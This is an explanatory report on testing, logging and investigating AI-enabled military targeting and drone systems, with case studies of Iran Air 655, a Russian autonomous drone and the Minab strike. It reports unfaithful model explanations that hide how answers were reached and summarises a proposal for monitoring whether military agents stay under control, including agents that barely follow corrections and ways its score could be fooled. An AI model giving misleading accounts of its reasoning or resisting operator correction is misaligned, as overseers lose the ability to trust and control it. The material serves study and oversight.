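Some results should match exactly when rerun, including date comparisons, signature checks and the monitor's verdicts on stored values. A neural network's outputs may need a tolerance, which engineers should measure on trusted machines before an incident. *Threshold Choice* advises setting a separate tolerance for each stage and using the median of several reruns, so that one odd run doesn't determine the result.

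Suppose engineers replay 1,000 stored cases on every approved type of machine, and in 999 of them the probability differs from the recorded one by at most 0.2 percentage points. They set the tolerance at 0.2 points. If the record contains 94.0%, a replay of 93.9% matches, but a replay of 91.5% needs an explanation. An audit of 5,000 unaltered cases will still produce about five mismatches, so one mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

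If the recorded probability is 90.1% and the replay gives 89.95%, the two agree within the tolerance, but only the recorded figure meets a 90% minimum. The investigator should report that the calculation checks out and that rounding could have changed the decision. The investigator must compare probabilities because two runs can produce different probabilities but the same label. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where the probabilities may differ even if the text is identical.

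For text, Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded output back into the model and check at each position whether it generates the same next word or word fragment, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. With the same random seed, over 98% of the words and fragments matched.

Investigators can't replay a recommendation if the vendor ran the model on its own servers and has since retired it, so the buyer's contract should require the vendor to deposit a copy of every version in use with an outside custodian. Even a perfect replay may only reproduce the original mistake, but investigators can also change one input, as testers do with a planner, and see whether the recommendation changes.

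### Why a model's own explanation is not a record

A language model can write a fluent account of why it recommended something, but that account is also model output and may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

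Barez and colleagues also review tests in which researchers slipped an answer into the question. Models usually adopted the answer and wrote a justification for it. One model from early 2025 acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and another about 39%. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava, who caution that such tests can overstate the problem. Newer models may also behave differently. But an investigator can't tell from the text alone which explanations are accurate.

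The model's explanation still belongs in the decision record if it appeared on the screen, because it may have persuaded the approver. The record should label it as model output and keep it separate from the inputs and rule checks. If the explanation cites a new fence in the image, investigators can edit out the fence and replay the case. If the recommendation stays the same, they have reason to doubt that the fence influenced it.

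### Ordering events across a swarm

Ordinary computer clocks drift by about 100 parts per million, according to *High-Speed Motion Planning for Aerial Swarms in Unknown and Cluttered Environments* (2024), so two clocks that agreed at launch can be 180 milliseconds apart after half an hour. Suppose drone 1 abstains and tells drone 2, but drone 2 still proposes an action 60 milliseconds later. If drone 2's clock is 180 milliseconds slow, the proposal will come before the abstention in a log sorted by time, and drone 2 will appear to have done nothing wrong.

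The standard remedy is a logical clock, which Leslie Lamport described in a 1978 paper cited by *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024). Each machine keeps a counter, adds one at every event and attaches the count to its messages. A machine that receives a higher count raises its own counter above that count. Suppose drone 1 abstains at count 41 and sends a message. When the message arrives, drone 2 raises its counter from 17 to 42, then numbers its proposal 43. The counts place the abstention before the proposal, whatever times the drones' clocks show.

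Counts can't order events on two machines that have not exchanged messages, directly or through other machines. Du and Chen also have every message list the fingerprints of the messages it is based on. Delivery receipts then show whether drone 2 received the abstention, and the list shows whether drone 2 claims to have used it.

Investigators also need real times, for example to compare a log with a video from the ground. The coordinator in the simulation by Kekatos and colleagues assigned a trusted time to each report and saved the report before forwarding it. This timestamp shows when the report arrived, which may be seconds after the event on a poor link. *Time, Simultaneity, and Causality in Wireless Networks with Sensing and Communications* (2024) points out that even a sensor's own timestamp may not give the moment when something happened. The record should therefore give a range, such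 as "between 14:00:00.1 and 14:00:00.4", and identify the clock. In an early version of Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, some programs used the computer's clock while the sensors used simulated time, so every reading looked out of date and the safety boards froze the whole fleet.

### Lost machines and limited radio

A drone may lose its log in a crash. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) warns that flight controllers hold important data, including the flight path, in memory that is erased when power is lost. The ground control station usually has most of the flight data, according to *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), but an autonomous swarm may be out of contact with its station for much of a mission.

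A swarm can rarely send its full logs by radio. If 50 members each log ten 2-kilobyte events a second, the swarm produces 1 megabyte a second, or 3.6 gigabytes an hour. If each member instead sends one 32-byte fingerprint a second, the total is 1.6 kilobytes a second, or 625 times less. A common type of signature adds 64 bytes to each message, which triples the traffic, so members might sign only every tenth fingerprint.

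The fingerprints can show that a surviving log was changed, but they can't recover a lost one. The swarm should therefore send the most important entries, the decision records, in full. If each of the 50 members makes one recommendation or abstention a minute, and each record takes 2 kilobytes, the records need about 1.7 kilobytes a second in total. Adding the fingerprints brings this to 3.3 kilobytes a second. The routine entries and original images stay on board.

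Members can also store copies of each other's decision records. If two other members hold a copy of each record and the swarm loses five of its 50 members at random, the chance of losing the original and both copies of a given record is about 1 in 2,000. Losses are seldom random because one explosion can destroy neighbouring drones, so the copies should go to members that are far apart.

The machine can't send fingerprints during jamming or radio silence. If it survives until the link returns, it can send one fingerprint that covers the whole gap. But that fingerprint can't reveal changes made to the entries before it was sent, so investigators should give entries from the gap less weight than those from before it.

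### Secrecy and custody

If an enemy captures a drone with a readable log, they may learn its sensors' weaknesses, its abstention limits and where the swarm has been. An investigator who recovers the drone may need the same information. The options for protecting the log differ in who can open it and whose cooperation that requires.

| Option | What the enemy gets from a captured machine | Who can open it for an investigation |
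|---|---|---|
| Readable log | Everything | Anyone who finds it |
| Encryption with the key on board | Everything, if they extract the key | The unit, or a skilled finder |
| Encryption that only the unit can undo | Machine identity and log size | The unit, if it agrees and still has the key |
| Encryption that any two of three custodians can undo | Machine identity and log size | Two custodians together |

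The last two options use public-key encryption, in which the machine can lock an entry but has no key to open it. If only the operating unit holds that key, it could withhold the key or claim to have lost it when under investigation. A single outside custodian could lose or leak the key. Suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of losing a key and a 2% chance of leaking it. If any two of three custodians can open the log together, the chance that it becomes unreadable falls to 0.7%, and the chance that leaked keys could open it falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume independent failures and would be much worse if all three custodians answered to the same commander.

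Custodians can disclose part of a log and keep the rest sealed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of its log by default and lets the owner disclose one event at a time. An investigator can then use a Merkle proof to check a single decision without learning about the rest of the mission. Because the owner could choose which events to disclose, the investigator should also see the numbered list of all entries, including sealed ones.

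A fingerprint can also reveal an entry's contents. If an entry can only be "A" or "B", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. The software should add a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and store that number with the encrypted contents.

Encryption doesn't stop a captor from using the machine's signing key. Du and Chen's guarantees assume that nobody steals a key, which is a poor assumption for a drone behind enemy lines. A forward-secure log limits the damage by replacing the key at short intervals and erasing the old one, so a captor can forge new entries but not old ones. The custodian should reject anything signed after the capture and treat entries since the last outside fingerprint as doubtful.

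The objection to encryption is strongest when victims or investigators on their side recover the wreck, because they then depend on the attacker's own institutions to open the log. The designer can help them by leaving the serial number and the latest signed fingerprint readable. These disclose little beyond who made and operated the drone, and if the custodians later produce a log, the finders can check whether it is the one the drone recorded.

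## Testing the safeguards before use

A decision record can show where a doubt was lost, but only after a real case has gone through the network. Testers can look for the same fault beforehand by running a case whose correct result they know. They have to test the whole network, because a doubt can be lost between two programs that each pass their own tests.

Suppose the fusion program gives a contact a 76% chance of being an A, a 4% chance of being a forbidden B, and 20% "unknown". Its team checks these figures and finds them correct. The planner's team tests the planner only on contacts with known labels, and it correctly enforces the 90% minimum for an A and the 5% cap on a B. When engineers connect the two programs, the planner ignores the "unknown" field, which it doesn't recognise, and scales the other figures up to total 100%. The planner now gives the contact a 95% chance of being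 an A and a 5% chance of being a B, so the contact passes both limits. It should have failed both, because 76% is too low for an A and the chance of a B could be as high as 24% when the unknown share is included.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to evaluate a model together with the other components and the people who use it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with the system's performance in operation.

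### Injecting a known doubt

The testers start with a stored case that the system correctly lets proceed. They change one thing at the earliest point, in the sensor data or the database, and write down the correct result for every later stage before running the changed case. They then read the fused estimate, the assignment, the approver's screen and the decision record.

In one possible test, a contact starts with even odds of being an A, and reports from a camera and an independent radar raise the probability to 94%. The testers then replace the radar report with a second reading of the camera's image. The fused estimate should fall to 80%, and the planner should send the contact for another look. If the fused estimate is 80% but the screen shows 94%, the fault lies somewhere between the fusion step and the display.

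| Injected problem | Fused estimate | Assignment | Screen | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt: the second report copies the first | 80%, one origin | Look again | 80%, with one source | Both reports, with the same origin tag |
| Conflict: a third sensor reports "not A" | 80%, with the conflict figure | Look again | Both sides of the disagreement | All three reports and the conflict figure |
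| Stale entry: seven days old, limit six | Date still attached | Hold and request a new observation | Age and reason for the hold | Failed check, with age and limit |
| Unfamiliar object: a type kept out of training | Larger "unknown" share | Refer to a person | "Unfamiliar", with no recommendation | Detector's reading and its limit |
| Lost link: testers cut it after approval | Time of the last update | Hold once the approval or evidence expires | Link lost, status unknown | The gap, and both logs once the link returns |

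A run passes only if all four entries in its row are correct. The copied report and the conflict both give 80%, so a tester who checks only the percentage could miss that the system has lost the reason for the doubt. The lost-link test matters because a monitor can treat silence as compliance, as the ordinary monitor did in Kekatos and colleagues' jamming test.

The testers should also run each case unchanged, because a system that holds everything would pass every test in the table but fail this one. They should then combine the five problems in pairs, which gives ten combinations. For example, combining a stale entry with a lost link tests whether a machine that can't reach the main database relies on its own old copy.

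The approvers should not know which cases contain a planted problem, and the test data should not carry an "exercise" label, because the programs might handle labelled data differently. The tests should run on a copy of the network. Otherwise, an invented contact could end up in the real intelligence database.

The supplier shouldn't know the test cases either. The Department of Defense manual calls for an independent test set that the developers can't see, that shares no examples with their data, and that includes inputs unlike the training data. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover the large language models that networks such as Maven already use.

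### How many trials a claim needs

If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a safeguard has no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A network that handles 1,000 such cases a day could still fail about once a day.

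| Failures in 3,000 trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% with that many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

The testers should set the number of trials in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adding trials until a lucky run lowers the bound. If engineers repair the fault behind a failure, the repaired system is a new version and the count restarts at zero.

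A test this strict also rejects good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A supplier who is confident in the system should therefore prefer a larger test that allows a few failures.

A trial counts towards a safeguard's miss rate only if it contains an error the safeguard should catch. If 3,000 ordinary cases include 30 stale entries and the system holds all 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for stale entries is 9.5%, because only those 30 cases count. Similarly, 3,000 trials in clear weather do not support any figure for haze.

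#### Repeated and simulated trials

Many test programmes make a few recordings and vary them. Suppose testers take 100 recordings and produce 30 versions of each, with different lighting or noise. If the versions of one recording always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 runs are worth 100 trials and the bound is 3%. A common approximation for partly related trials is

effective trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

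where *m* is the number of versions per recording and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 190 trials, and the bound is about 1.5%.

Simulated trials are also limited because a simulator can reveal only the failures its designers made possible. To estimate how many it misses, engineers can try to recreate known field failures in it. If eight out of ten recur, the simulator seems to reproduce 80% of failures, but with only ten cases the true share could be as low as 49%. A failure rate of at most 0.1% in simulation could then mean a rate as high as about 0.2% in the field, assuming the simulator also presents situations in realistic proportions.

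Sofia and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with software alone, then adding the real hardware and then the complete system, and ending with field trials. They also favour search-based testing, in which a program looks for the situations most likely to break the system. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the program selects difficult cases.

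#### After an update

A new model can fail where the old one succeeded, so the old count doesn't apply to it. Even converting a model to run on a smaller computer can change it, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider the effects of conversion. The manual also requires programme managers to define in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests.

After a change to the model or rule set, testers can begin by replaying stored cases and examining every one that moves from "hold" to "release". If the enforcement monitor is small, they can also retest it exhaustively after a rule change. They should repeat the injection tests when the database format changes, because a renamed date field could defeat the age check even if the model stays the same.

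Stored cases become less useful for testing as developers learn from them. If each weekly update needs 500 cases that no developer has seen, a year of updates uses 26,000, and each batch supports a bound of only 0.6%. An owner who can't collect that many has to accept fewer updates or a weaker claim.

### The Controllability Trap

Tests before use can't show whether people still control a system several hours into a mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes a way to measure this control continuously for military AI agents, which are programs that interpret instructions, plan and use tools by themselves. It describes six ways to lose control and gives a metric for each.

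| Failure | Metric | Difficulty in measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misinterprets an instruction | Average closeness of intended and actual meaning | Needs an agreed scale of distance between meanings |
| It accepts a correction but barely changes course | Actual change ÷ intended change | Easy for sensor time, hard for a whole plan |
| Its own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | The operator must keep stating figures |
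| Small steps add up to something irreversible | Share of an "irreversibility budget" left | Someone must score every possible action from 0 to 1 |
| The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed briefing | Easy, but a confirmation doesn't prove understanding |
| Machines react to each other's odd behaviour until nobody controls the group | Share that obey test commands and follow their orders | Needs working links |

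Software converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1, and the Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they go to a safe state. A program outside the agents enforces these restrictions.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission of eight surveillance drones. False sensor data lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it, and the score falls to 0.58. The commander resets that drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86.

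The time since the last briefing is ready to use, as are the test commands, which are small, harmless corrections that the agent can't tell from ordinary orders. The other metrics still need definitions, and Sahoo lists their calibration as unfinished work. In the example, the scores depend heavily on how the metrics are defined. A correction ratio of 0.92 scores 0.92 at the start, but a later ratio of 0.4 scores 0.67 because Sahoo divides it by a target of 0.6. Without that division, as at the start, it would score 0.40, at the very bottom of the "reversible actions only" band.

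Taking the lowest figure is much safer than taking an average. If five metrics are perfect and one is zero, the average is 0.83, which would count as normal, while the lowest is 0. But a single metric can still be high despite a fatal weakness. If one of the eight drones stops obeying, the metric that measures this is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, and the mission continues as normal. If an agent understands 99 test instructions perfectly and completely misreads the hundredth, "abort", it scores 0.99.

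The confidence gap has a worse flaw. An operator who simply copies the agent's figures reduces the gap to zero, so automation bias would look like excellent control. The score also doesn't measure whether an identification is correct, so the agent and the operator can agree on the wrong label and score 1.

The score can also rise when control hasn't improved. In the example, the remaining irreversibility budget falls to 0.71, yet the combined score later reaches 0.86. The budget doesn't refill on its own, so the commander must have granted more. An owner who adopts the proposal should show all six figures, log every new grant, and treat some events, such as a drone ignoring an abort order, as grounds for an immediate hold whatever the score.

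### A safety case for abstention

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with that claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each, so readers don't have to work out for themselves what the test reports prove.

Suppose staff use classifier 4.1 and rule set 18 to watch fixed sites in one region by day. The claim is that, in this use, the system wrongly gives a recommendation in fewer than 0.1% of cases that meet any one of the five grounds for abstention.

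| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The five grounds cover the ways in which evidence can be too poor | Review of past mistakes and exercises | A mistake to which no ground applied |
| The system detects each ground | 4,600 independent injected cases per ground, no failures | A failure, or conditions the cases didn't include |
| No recommendation can bypass the monitor | Attempts to send one through every connection | An old interface missing from the list |
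| Each abstention reaches a person and the log | Injection tests through to the screen and record | A held contact that vanishes from the queue |
| Staff leave the rule switched on | Counts of waivers in exercises | Waivers for most holds |

Each ground needs about 4,600 trials instead of 3,000 because the case makes five statistical claims at once, one per ground. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Limiting each claim's chance to 1% keeps the overall chance within 5%, but raises the total to about 23,000 trials.

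On present evidence, this safety case would probably fail for unfamiliar objects. Even at its best, Rainey and colleagues' detector missed 4% of the real radar images from a steeper angle, forty times the permitted rate. The owner could exclude such angles from the stated use or claim a much weaker figure. Either would be more honest than reporting an overall average that hides the high miss rate at those angles.

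People who write safety cases usually want approval, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. A reviewer who reports to someone else should therefore try to refute each claim, and the owner should publish these attempts with the case within the organisation.

### Moving civilian methods into defence

Car makers and aircraft builders already use many of these methods. In their August 2026 white paper for fortiss, Sofia and colleagues ask what the methods still lack before a military can rely on them. OpenSBT, for example, is a search-based testing tool that engineers have used on automatic emergency braking in two driving simulators. It could be used to search for jamming or false signals that mislead a drone, instead of situations that cause a crash. Nobody has yet validated it under those conditions.

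The paper rates most of its methods at 5 or 6 on a nine-point readiness scale, meaning they work in realistic civilian settings. The missing evidence is nearly always about how they perform against an opponent who is trying to make the system fail. Such an opponent can study the test report, unlike civilian hazards such as the rain a braking system has to cope with.

The white paper also addresses how much retesting a change requires. Under incremental certification, engineers recheck only the parts of the safety case that depend on the changed module. A tool called the Evidential Tool Bus already produces a dated evidence record with each software patch. Incremental certification works only if engineers have traced every dependency. They can easily miss one, as the planner that rescaled the "unknown" share shows, so the whole network still needs periodic testing.

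The timetable fortiss proposes puts adversarial testing in 2026–27, a demonstration of incremental certification in 2027–29, and studies with real operators in 2029–30. fortiss has an interest in the programme because it offers itself as a partner. The operator studies would still come years after Maven acquired 100,000 users.

### Independent testing in the US military

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant functions were slowing the deployment of new systems.

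The main account of the effects is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Its staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the earlier total at 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. That leaves about four programmes per post, up from three, and there would be nearly six if the office still oversaw 265.

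Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that there was a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Programmes on a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", get the least oversight. According to the letter, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes by February 2026.

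The public can also check less. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website. The stated reason was a fear that enemies would use AI to exploit them, according to *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (2026). That fear is a reasonable ground for withholding details of specific weaknesses, but it doesn't explain withholding whether a test took place. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived copies of the reports.

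Besides the 2024 manual, the Pentagon issued guidebooks in 2025 on testing AI-enabled systems and autonomous systems during development. The one on autonomous systems has a section on Directive 3000.09. People and places to apply this guidance are in shorter supply. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E acknowledged gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked kill chains on open-air ranges.

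### Signs of an inadequate test programme

A reviewer can learn a lot by asking which tests the system failed. If a programme reports no failures, its tests may have been too easy, or someone may have reclassified the failures as operator error. The reviewer can then ask for the pass conditions and when they were written. Conditions written after the results prove little, because they could have been chosen to fit those results.

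Other warning signs are a single accuracy figure for all conditions, a count of runs without the number of independent recordings, and test cases that the supplier chose. The reviewer should also compare the model version in the test report with the one in service. If the report doesn't cover jamming, missing data or a case where abstaining was correct, the programme has tested the system's performance but not its safeguards.

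### When urgency is a reason to field early

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths, because troops and civilians are left with the old method in the meantime. Sofia and colleagues point to Ukraine, where quick software changes can affect the fighting within months. Real use also reveals problems that no test range would. According to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy relies on rapid experimentation and "barrier removal" but also calls for continuous testing.

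Some of the tests are quick enough that urgency doesn't excuse skipping them. If an automated injection case runs in ten seconds, ten machines can finish 23,000 cases in under seven hours. Twenty teams of approvers, spending 30 minutes on each case, can review 300 cases between them in a working day. Collecting thousands of independent recordings takes far longer, so urgency is a much stronger argument for skipping that work.

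Real use is also a poor substitute for a test, because operators may never learn what a distant contact was. A safer way to gain field experience is to run the new system alongside the old one and record its recommendations without showing them to anyone who could act on them. Staff can then compare the two systems in cases where the contact is later identified.

Urgency can justify a weaker claim, as long as the owner states it. With 150 independent trials per ground and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for each ground is about 2%. If the existing method lets through 5% of such cases, waiting years to prove a bound of 0.1% would keep a worse method in use. But even with a lower error rate, the new system can make more errors in total if it handles many more cases, so an owner who fields it early should cap the number of cases it handles and raise the cap only as the evidence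 grows.

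## Investigating an incident afterwards

A network that has passed every test can still contribute to a wrong identification in the field. Investigators then have to work back from the harm to the fault in six steps: preserve the records, establish the timeline, replay the recommendation, find where uncertainty was first lost, test whether a safeguard would have changed the result, and distinguish faults of data, design, command and use.

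States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces, even if no violation has been proven. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, this duty comes from customary law, and Pentagon rules also make reporting and investigation mandatory.

### From preserved records to faults

After an incident, neither people nor programs should be able to change the records, because repairs can destroy as much evidence as a cover-up. Maven has had dozens of changes since the Minab strike, so investigators need the version that ran on 28 February and the database as it stood that morning. Within hours of an incident, an officer outside the unit should copy the logs, databases, rule sets and model versions, and send digital fingerprints of the copies to another body. Investigators should interview witnesses separately before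 showing them any logs, because people who have seen a log may remember what it contains instead of what they saw.

The timeline needs to show up to three times for each item: when the event happened, when the message about it arrived, and when a person could first see it. A warning that reached a server at 14:03 but didn't appear on a screen until 14:09 can't have influenced an approval at 14:06.

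Investigators then replay the recommendation using the stored inputs and software versions. If the result matches the record, they can trace the uncertainty from stage to stage. Suppose that in an exercise, a system recommended treating a contact as type A and an officer approved, but the contact was type B, which was forbidden.

| Stage | Chance of an A | Chance of a B | New evidence at this stage |
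|---|---|---|---|
| Stored intelligence | 20% | 64% | Database entry |
| Classification | 50% | 40% | One camera image |
| Fusion | 80% | 16% | None; the "radar" report was a second reading of the image |
| Assignment | "A" | Not passed on | None |
| Approval screen | "A" | Not shown | None |

The first fault is in the fusion program, which counted the same image more than once and raised the chance of an A from 50% to 80% without new evidence. If it had counted the image once, "A" would still have been the most likely label at 50%, and the planner would still have passed it on. The decisive fault is that the planner didn't enforce a 90% minimum, which would have held the contact at either 50% or 80%.

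Investigators who tested only the first fault might conclude that nothing could have prevented the error. If they reported only the decisive fault, they would leave another serious fault in place. With one more copy of the same image, the fusion program would have calculated a 94% chance of an A and just under a 5% chance of a B. Even a correctly working planner with a 90% minimum and a 5% cap would have accepted those figures.

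It is harder to test whether a person would have decided differently. Investigators can mix the case in with ordinary ones and give them to 40 trained reviewers who don't know the outcome. Half see the original screen, and the other half also see the 16% chance of a B. If 3 of the first 20 refuse the recommendation and 14 of the second 20 do, the missing figure probably mattered. The first group is also a fair comparison for the officer who approved the recommendation. If the other 17 in that group approve it too, disciplining the officer is unlikely to prevent the next mistake.

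The last step sorts the faults by who can correct them.

| Type of fault | Example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database entry is nine years old | Analysts and the database's owner |
| Design | The planner drops the chance of a B | Engineers and the vendor |
| Command | Each team has to handle 12 cases in six hours | The commander who sets the pace |
| Use | The approver overlooks a dispute shown on the screen | The approver and those who train approvers |

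The four categories overlap, and one incident can involve all of them. An approver who overlooks a dispute after eleven hours on shift has made a mistake in use, but someone else set the length of the shift.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar tracks on tape, so the Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare what the sensors had measured with what the crew had reported.

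The tapes showed that the airliner was inside a civil air corridor, transmitting a civilian code, and climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Data from a nearby frigate matched the tapes. Yet in the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the missiles destroyed the airliner only about seven minutes after it took off.

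The crew had begun to lose their doubt before anyone mentioned a descent. They first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", because military and civilian aircraft shared the airport it had left. Then an operator reported a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The tapes contained no such code from the airliner. The operator's equipment was probably still reading signals from around the airport after the airliner had moved away. If so, the code would have appeared whether the contact was an airliner or a fighter, so it was not evidence for either (its likelihood ratio was 1). Some of the crew treated it as strong evidence. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and unconsciously distorting data to fit the expected threat may have played a major part in the incident.

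The combat system recorded measurements that fitted an airliner, but the crew assigned the aircraft's label. Kahn and colleagues therefore go beyond this evidence when they say the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The large screens didn't show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens. That would have made the false report of a descent easier to challenge, but the captain might still have fired, because fighters also climb and the aircraft was approaching without answering the ship's warnings.

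O'Connor recounts that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. That explanation covers mistakes in using the system but leaves out the display's faulty design and the command decision to pursue gunboats close to a civil air route. The radar data were correct throughout, so a more accurate sensor would not have helped.

The Navy's investigators recommended no disciplinary action against anyone on the ship. The Pentagon published an unclassified version of their report the month after the shoot-down, so outsiders could use the Navy's own evidence to dispute the recommendation.

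### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators had wreckage but no known flight log. The public account comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise. Most of the account's technical claims come from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage.

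| Claim | Basis, and who supplied it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No operator was steering | Ukrainian investigators found no control antennas, and the group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Whether the drone chose its own target or flew to preset coordinates |
| It navigated by camera | Ukrainian officials found terrain images on an unencrypted Nvidia module | Whether it was on its intended course |
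| It was set to find propane tanks | Ukrainian experts read code listing the types of object to recognise and attack | What it detected that day, and with what confidence |
| It missed its target | Ukrainian sources said it failed to get round a building near the station | Whether it had already selected a tank |

The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomy. They rule out remote control, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The code for recognising propane tanks is much better evidence, because a drone that only follows coordinates would not need it.

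It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza writes that the unencrypted module was in the drone that struck the city, whereas The Insider describes modules from the wreckage of other drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two largely intact drones, and the reporters photographed a module in each, but the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone probably carried the same software, but two matching drones don't prove it. If one drone in a group of six had different software, two picked at random would still match two times in three.

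Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. This confirmation is independent of Ukraine's government, but it covers only the hardware, not the account of what the software did.

With a copy of the software, investigators can run it on pictures of the station from several angles to see what it tends to mark as a tank, and whether that includes water tanks or parked lorries. But they can't reproduce the decision on 6 July without the images from the drone's camera, which the explosion may have destroyed.

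If the Ukrainian account is right, better identification would not have saved the three people. An operator had sent the drone to a petrol station, it was looking for a type of object found there, and it hit a building on the way. A monitor with a map of protected sites could have blocked the mission only if the officers who signed the map had put petrol stations on it. Command would then be mainly at fault, and the drone's failure to get round the building would be a design fault. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it serves military purposes, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any such use here.

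The investigators learned this much only because nobody had encrypted the module. If it had been encrypted, they would have found a computer and no antenna, but learned little about what the drone was meant to find. The side that launches a one-way drone can avoid depending on the wreck by storing a record on the ground before take-off. The record would include the software version, the area, the permitted types of object and the name of the person who approved the mission. Russian forces may hold such a record, but Ukrainian investigators cannot compel them to release it.

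### The inquiry after Minab

The strike on the school in Minab resulted from an old database entry that nobody had corrected. US investigators had far better access to the evidence in this case. They could question the people involved and consult the databases, but getting the findings to anyone else has been difficult.

After a strike, the US military carries out a "battle damage assessment" in up to three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two within a week and found that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told CNN that commanders had not ordered the third stage by early July. The sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

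A US official replied that a separate investigation, announced in March, was meant to replace the third stage. The official argued that the incident needed an independent body with no ties to Central Command or other agencies that might have had a role in the strike, and that the two reviews could not happen at once. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying they could have run at the same time, with the DIA's review used as evidence for the inquiry.

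The official has a point about independence, because the DIA oversees the database that contained the wrong label and would have been examining its own work. That is a reason to give the imagery to analysts from another agency, or to keep the DIA away from the conclusions, but it doesn't explain why the two reviews had to exclude each other. Civil aviation has long separated inquiries that look for causes from proceedings that assign blame, so that airlines can correct a dangerous fault before anyone settles who was responsible.

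The separation matters more while a war is still being fought. According to CNN's sources, Central Command "locked down" what it had learned from interviews and let only a handful of officers see it, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A short notice within days, such as "do not rely on this database for the age of a site", would have revealed little about who was at fault.

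The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted the findings in April. The US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. In May, the head of Central Command told Congress that the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In their July letter to Hegseth, the 25 senators asked for the unredacted report, a public version and a plan to prevent a repetition within a week, by 20 July (U.S. Senate letter).

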